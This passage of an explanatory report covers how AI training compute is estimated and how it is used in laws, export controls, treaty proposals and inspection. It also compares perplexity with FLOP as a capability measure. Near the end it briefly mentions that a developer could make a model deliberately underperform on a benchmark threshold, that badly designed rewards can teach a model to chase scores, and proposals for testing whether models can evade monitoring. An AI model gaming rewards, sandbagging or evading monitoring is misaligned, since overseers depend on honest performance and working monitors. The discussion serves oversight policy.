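Many leading developers publish neither a FLOP total nor enough information to calculate one, so the FLOP trend is partly based on guesses. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic suggested a training cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, which Epoch AI converted into an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

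Sometimes a developer gives only a comparison with another model. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the total Inflection had disclosed for its previous model. Inflection-2.5 performed better than that model, so Epoch AI assumed it had used at least as much compute. The higher figure puts Inflection-2.5 at the EU's threshold instead of below it.

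When less information is available, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using curves of score against compute. For this list, it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family and took the median estimate across benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute was known, hiding the true values. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

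The method tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because better training methods raise scores without extra compute. Epoch AI therefore did not apply it to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out after the other models being estimated. Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on how long they run when answering.

Using these estimates to test whether compute predicts capability would be circular. Suppose the curve for a benchmark links a score of 70% with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A new model that scores 70% will get an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever its developer actually used, and will therefore fall on the curve. A study with many such models would find a close relationship between compute and scores even if the real totals were widely scattered. It would also miss algorithmic progress, since a model that scored well because of better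 methods would appear to have used more compute. Epoch AI records the method behind each estimate so that researchers can exclude these models.

Different methods can also give very different estimates for the same model. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. Denain and Wu's guesses about OpenAI's cluster imply 86 to 396 million H100-hours. At 40% of the H100's peak 16-bit throughput, that equals 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or two to nine times Epoch's figure.

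### The largest known run and the confidence bands

Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest with a public estimate. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run a year later would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but no model has a public estimate that high. Either growth has slowed or, more likely, developers no longer disclose enough for outsiders to measure it.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries. It gives compute estimates for 25 of them, and Epoch AI rates only nine of those estimates as high-precision. The eight models without estimates, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are on the list only because their performance and their developers' resources suggest a training run of that size. The newest entries date from about mid-2025, so the list has no estimates for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6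 Astra.

Epoch AI's database gives each model one of three confidence labels, each representing a 90% interval. The last column below converts these intervals into time, assuming fivefold growth a year.

| Label | True value is probably within | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | 8 months either way |
| Likely | a factor of 10 either way | 17 months either way |
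| Speculative | a factor of 31 either way | 26 months either way |

The label covers a model's compute, parameter count and amount of training data, and reflects whichever is least certain. The compute figure may therefore be more certain than the label indicates.

The top of even the narrowest band is nine times its bottom, a wider range than most errors from units and counting produce. Counting a multiply-add as one operation changes a total by a factor of two. Converting H100-hours to FLOP without knowing the format or utilisation leaves up to a fivefold range, and choosing which computations to include made a 4.6-fold difference in the invented example of a model with a teacher. These differences matter little for a Speculative estimate, but they can easily be the largest source of disagreement about a model whose developer published its size and amount of training text, because the real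 uncertainty is then far smaller than a factor of three.

Random errors in individual estimates partly cancel out when a trend covers dozens of models, and an error that multiplies every total by the same factor leaves the measured growth rate unchanged. An error that grows over time distorts that rate. If totals from 2020 were complete but totals from 2026 left out half of the computation, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, a true growth rate of 5.6-fold a year would look like fivefold.

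### Effective compute

FLOP totals don't account for better training methods, which let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute is meant to include them by multiplying a model's training compute by an estimate of how much more efficient algorithms have become since a base year. The result is roughly how much compute the model would have needed with the base year's methods.

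Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024, using language models released up to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error had halved about every eight months. Over two years, that makes algorithms eight times as efficient. Treating GPT-4 as a 2023 model and Grok 4 as a 2025 one, Grok 4's effective compute in 2023 terms would be:

5 × 10^26 × 2^(24/8) = 4 × 10^27 FLOP

Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, but about 190 times as much effective compute. At the same rate of algorithmic progress, fivefold annual growth in FLOP would become 14-fold annual growth in effective compute. The 95% interval for the time it takes to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance ran from 5 to 14 months, so Grok 4's effective compute could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^27 to 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, even if its FLOP total were exactly right.

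Thomas Larsen objects in an AI Alignment Forum post that the multiplier depends on the benchmark. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step can improve its answers to difficult questions without making it better at predicting text. The multiplier for that technique is one when measured by prediction error but could be large when measured by test scores.

OpenAI's own figures show how much this can matter. In November 2026, the company published measurements of perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on it, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training stages and the move to reasoning models. An effective-compute figure based on perplexity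 would miss nearly all of it. (Changes in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison somewhat.)

Larsen's other main objection is that the multiplier can depend on the size of the model. Suppose that the loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute under a new method and the 0.04 power under an old one, and that the two perform equally at 10^18 FLOP. To match the new method at 10^20 FLOP, the old one needs about 3 times as much compute, and at 10^26 FLOP it needs 100 times as much. So no single multiplier describes how much better the new method is. If the old method stopped improving with more compute, the multiplier could reach a million while the difference in ability stayed small.

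AI companies have used "effective compute" in their safety policies without settling these points. When Larsen wrote, OpenAI promised to run safety evaluations after any increase of more than twofold in effective compute but did not define the term. Anthropic named prediction error as one way to track it but did not specify the baseline methods or the scale. Larsen would rather use a benchmark that is cheap to run, with a thorough evaluation after every 5% gain in score. A developer could game that by making its model do badly on the benchmark, but it could lower its measured effective compute in the same way.

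The case for effective compute is that raw FLOP has a worse flaw, because it leaves out algorithmic progress. A commenter on Larsen's post notes that after a large algorithmic improvement, two models with the same FLOP total could differ greatly in capability, while a good safety threshold should follow the risk closely. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR making a related point, that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a raw FLOP total cannot show. For a forecast, a rough multiplier is almost certainly better than assuming that algorithms never improve. A safety rule needs more precision, and a twofold increase in effective compute has no definite size until someone specifies the benchmark, the baseline methods and the scale.

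## Compute units in laws, export controls and verification

Laws about AI models set their thresholds in FLOP, while rules about hardware set theirs in chip speed. Training a finished model took a fixed number of operations, which its developer can compare with the legal threshold. An export official has to decide on a chip before anyone knows how long it will run or at what utilisation, so the official can only regulate its specifications.

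The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. The order didn't specify a number format for the cluster's speed, so the cluster threshold was about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed but about 51,000 at 8-bit speed.

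### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which obliges its developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the operations. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the guidelines, from 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

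The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide which models are general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based the figure on eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It treats the criterion as indicative. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

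Developers count only the computation that directly updates the model's weights toward the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, they count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes training a teacher model, evaluations, recomputation, and experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learned from them.

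The Commission's guidelines still leave at least one important gap, because they don't specify whether the teacher's probabilities count. If those are included, the invented model that came to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP under Erben and colleagues' rule comes to 1.11 × 10^25 under the Commission's, because the Commission adds the synthetic data. Without the probabilities, the Commission's total is 9.1 × 10^24, below the threshold.

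Developers can estimate compute from the hardware, from the model's design, or in any other way, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Operations in all number formats count equally. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours, for which it assumes 16-bit speed and 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

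Fifty per cent is a high guess, since the large runs described earlier had measured utilisations of 21–49%. If the true figure were below 35%, this estimate would fall outside the Commission's margin.

The 30% margin also means that a developer who honestly estimates 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP may have reached the 10^25 threshold. Developers who cross the threshold must report their total to two significant figures, although the second figure means little when the error can be that large.

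For dense models, the guidelines allow the 6ND shortcut. According to a footnote, it is safe when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This looks like a slip, because in Kaplan and colleagues' derivation the model's width has to be much larger than that. With a context of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is about 10,900, and every modern language model has more parameters than that. A model with a width of 4,096 would pass the footnote's test, even though attention could more than triple its operation count.

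Developers must estimate a model's training compute before the main pre-training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 FLOP. They can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but they can't argue that their safety measures remove the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

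### The 10^26 threshold in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". If the law didn't count integer operations, developers could avoid the threshold by training with them on chips such as the A100, whose fast 8-bit mode works only on integers. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

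A threshold that high may miss many of the strongest models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some much less. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, credits the disclosure to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish and says the group includes models that advanced the frontier. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Grok 4, from 2025, used more than five times as much training compute as any model in that group.

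McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

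The lower figure is part of a proposal aimed mainly at the US federal government. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Without the revenue and spending tests, a 10^25 threshold would also start to cover universities and small companies as training gets cheaper. Anthropic wants the criteria reviewed at least once a year and eventually replaced by thresholds based on capability.

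### What a threshold in hours would have caught

Legislators could have written their thresholds in chip-hours. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, the EU's threshold converts to

10^25 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) = 7.0 million H100-hours

In 8-bit, the peak rate doubles and the result is 3.5 million H100-hours. The table applies both versions to four models whose developers published their chip-hours. All four were trained on chips with the same peak rate as the H100, and the FLOP totals come from 6ND. The figure for Llama 3.1 70B assumes that Meta trained it on as much text as the 405B model.

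| Model | Chip-hours | FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 7.0 million hours | Above 3.5 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.6 × 10^24 | no | on the line | yes |
| Apertus-70B | 6 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | no | no | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | no | no | no |

The 3.5-million-hour threshold covers two extra models because both were trained at well below 40% of the 8-bit peak. A threshold in hours would therefore have regulated some developers for using their chips inefficiently, and they could have avoided it with better software.

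Measuring compute in chip-hours would also have given more weight to reinforcement learning, which takes up a much larger share of chip-hours than of FLOP. That might have been an unintended benefit, since reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning.

The bigger problem is that chips keep getting faster. On NVIDIA's Rubin chips in 8-bit at 40% utilisation, 7.0 million hours would supply about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 18 times the EU threshold. Writing the law in H100e-hours would correct for most of the difference in speed, but legislators would have to choose a number format for the conversion. They don't have to mention hardware if they write the law in FLOP.

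### Chip speed in export controls

US export controls measure chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed weighted by bit length. The original rule, from October 2022, covered chips that reached 4,800 on an early version of this measure and could exchange at least 600 GB of data per second with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, whose slower links kept it outside the rule. In October 2023, the government dropped the link-speed condition and controlled every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also added lower TPP limits for chips with high performance for their area.

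NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under another limit of 2,400. TPP does not reflect the H20's fast memory. In April 2025, the US government began requiring an export licence for the H20 and other chips with similar memory or link speeds.

A January 2026 rule explicitly included memory. The Commerce Department agreed to consider exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 GB per second.

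| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Below the 2023 limit of 4,800 TPP | Within both January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes | yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | no | yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | no | yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | no | no |

TPP can also limit quantities, because it adds up across chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave most countries a quota of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

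790 million / 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The same quota would have bought about 21,900 B200s but only 14,600 B300s. The B300's higher TPP comes only from its 4-bit speed, so a country that trained in 8-bit would have had a third less usable capacity if it had chosen the newer chip.

The quota did not limit the size of a training run. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, 50,000 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP in about six days and 10^26 in about two months. The rule separately controlled the export of unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply.

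### A treaty with limits in both units

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, want much lower limits. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

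Their draft also limits hardware. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100e in a monitored facility. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit, which Scher and colleagues assume for their cost estimates, the largest unmonitored cluster would run at

16 × (1,979 × 10^12) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

A cluster at the hardware limit would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about a week to reach 10^22. The limit would therefore help enforce the ban, but someone could fairly easily do a run that needed approval without asking for it. Someone could also link several small clusters over the internet, although slow connections would make this inefficient.

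A fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would perform as well as a run of about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP today. Largely for this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, although such research is much harder to define or detect than a training run. They set the limits low because, as they admit, nobody knows how much training would be dangerous.

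Limits could also apply to a company's total compute rather than to each model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that AI companies spend on improving capabilities. The limit would cover experiments, which use most of a developer's research compute and which the EU's count largely leaves out. The simplest definition would treat everything a company does as work on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one that exempts some safety work and products, and they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than leave a loophole.

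### What an inspector can see

An inspector can use delivery records, electricity use and cloud bills to estimate how many chips a developer used and for how long, without the developer's help. The parameter count, number of training tokens, utilisation and number format have to come from the developer.

The number of chips and the hours they ran set an upper limit on training compute. Even at the H100's peak 8-bit rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 1.4 million H100-hours, so a company that used fewer cannot have crossed the EU threshold. This check can rule out small companies without requiring them to reveal secrets, but it can't rule out large ones, because 100,000 H100s supply that many H100-hours in 14 hours.

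For large developers, Erben and colleagues propose checking whether the compute estimate based on hardware agrees with the one based on the model's design. Suppose a developer declares 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but inspectors find that it ran 16,000 H100s for 60 days, or 23 million H100-hours. At their 16-bit peak, those chips could have performed 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the declared total implies a utilisation of only 11%. At 20% utilisation, the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical, the true total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer should have notified the Commission.

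The mismatch doesn't prove that the developer lied, because the chips may have spent weeks on failed runs or on answering customers' queries. Meta's published hours for Llama 3.1 8B imply a utilisation of just 14%, and nobody suspects Meta of hiding a larger model. But the inspectors would know to ask next for the logs showing what ran on the chips during those 60 days.

Comparing estimates can't reveal a run that the developer never declared. Erben and colleagues discuss finding such runs by monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues go further by including the tracking of newly made chips, short-notice inspections and help from intelligence agencies.

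Monitoring chip use can begin with determining whether chips are training a model or running a finished one. Reinforcement learning has made this harder, because generating a model's attempts at tasks during training uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. A large part of a training run could therefore look like ordinary customer use.

### Compute as a proxy, and perplexity as an alternative

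The main objection to all these rules is that compute is a weak proxy for what a model can do. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened, because developers now also rely on synthetic data, self-play and longer reasoning when a model answers. They still consider compute the best proxy available before a model is released, because other measures do worse on practical requirements, such as being easy to estimate early and possible for outsiders to check.

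They recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than expecting a fixed amount of compute to match a fixed level of ability. Anthropic's disclosure raises a problem for this more modest use too. If some of the best models were trained with less compute than their weaker rivals, a list ranked by compute will leave them out. A low threshold would include them, but also many models that deserve less attention.

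OpenAI has proposed measuring something closer to ability than compute. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by their perplexity on text the models have not seen. A perplexity of two means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss used in scaling laws, and lower values are better.

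GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 started producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities at 0.68–0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better.

Unlike FLOP, perplexity rewards better methods as well as more computing. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 law gives a rough sense of how much is at stake. With unchanged methods, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take

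(0.91 / 0.76)^(1/0.050) ≈ 37

times as much compute. That law was a fit to ordinary text and OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, so the factor could be far off. The private code is a problem in itself, because outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set capability thresholds. They call perplexity the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. But as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, Pachocki gave no figure or date for a first limit.

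Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, who wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper with McCandlish and others, objects mainly that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese account of the reply, gives his comparison of OpenAI's models. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

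| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A FLOP total at least includes reinforcement learning, even if with little weight. Pachocki himself had listed this weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing developers that use different training and test data.

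Kaplan also objects that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pre-training alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. He would combine capability benchmarks with outside auditors working inside the companies, a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor, and direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

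A perplexity threshold would also be harder to enforce than a compute threshold. Developers can forecast perplexity before training, but an inspector could confirm it only by running the finished base model on an agreed text that the developer had never trained on. The inspector could learn almost nothing about it by counting chips and hours. A regulator who adopted perplexity would probably still need a compute threshold to decide which models to test.
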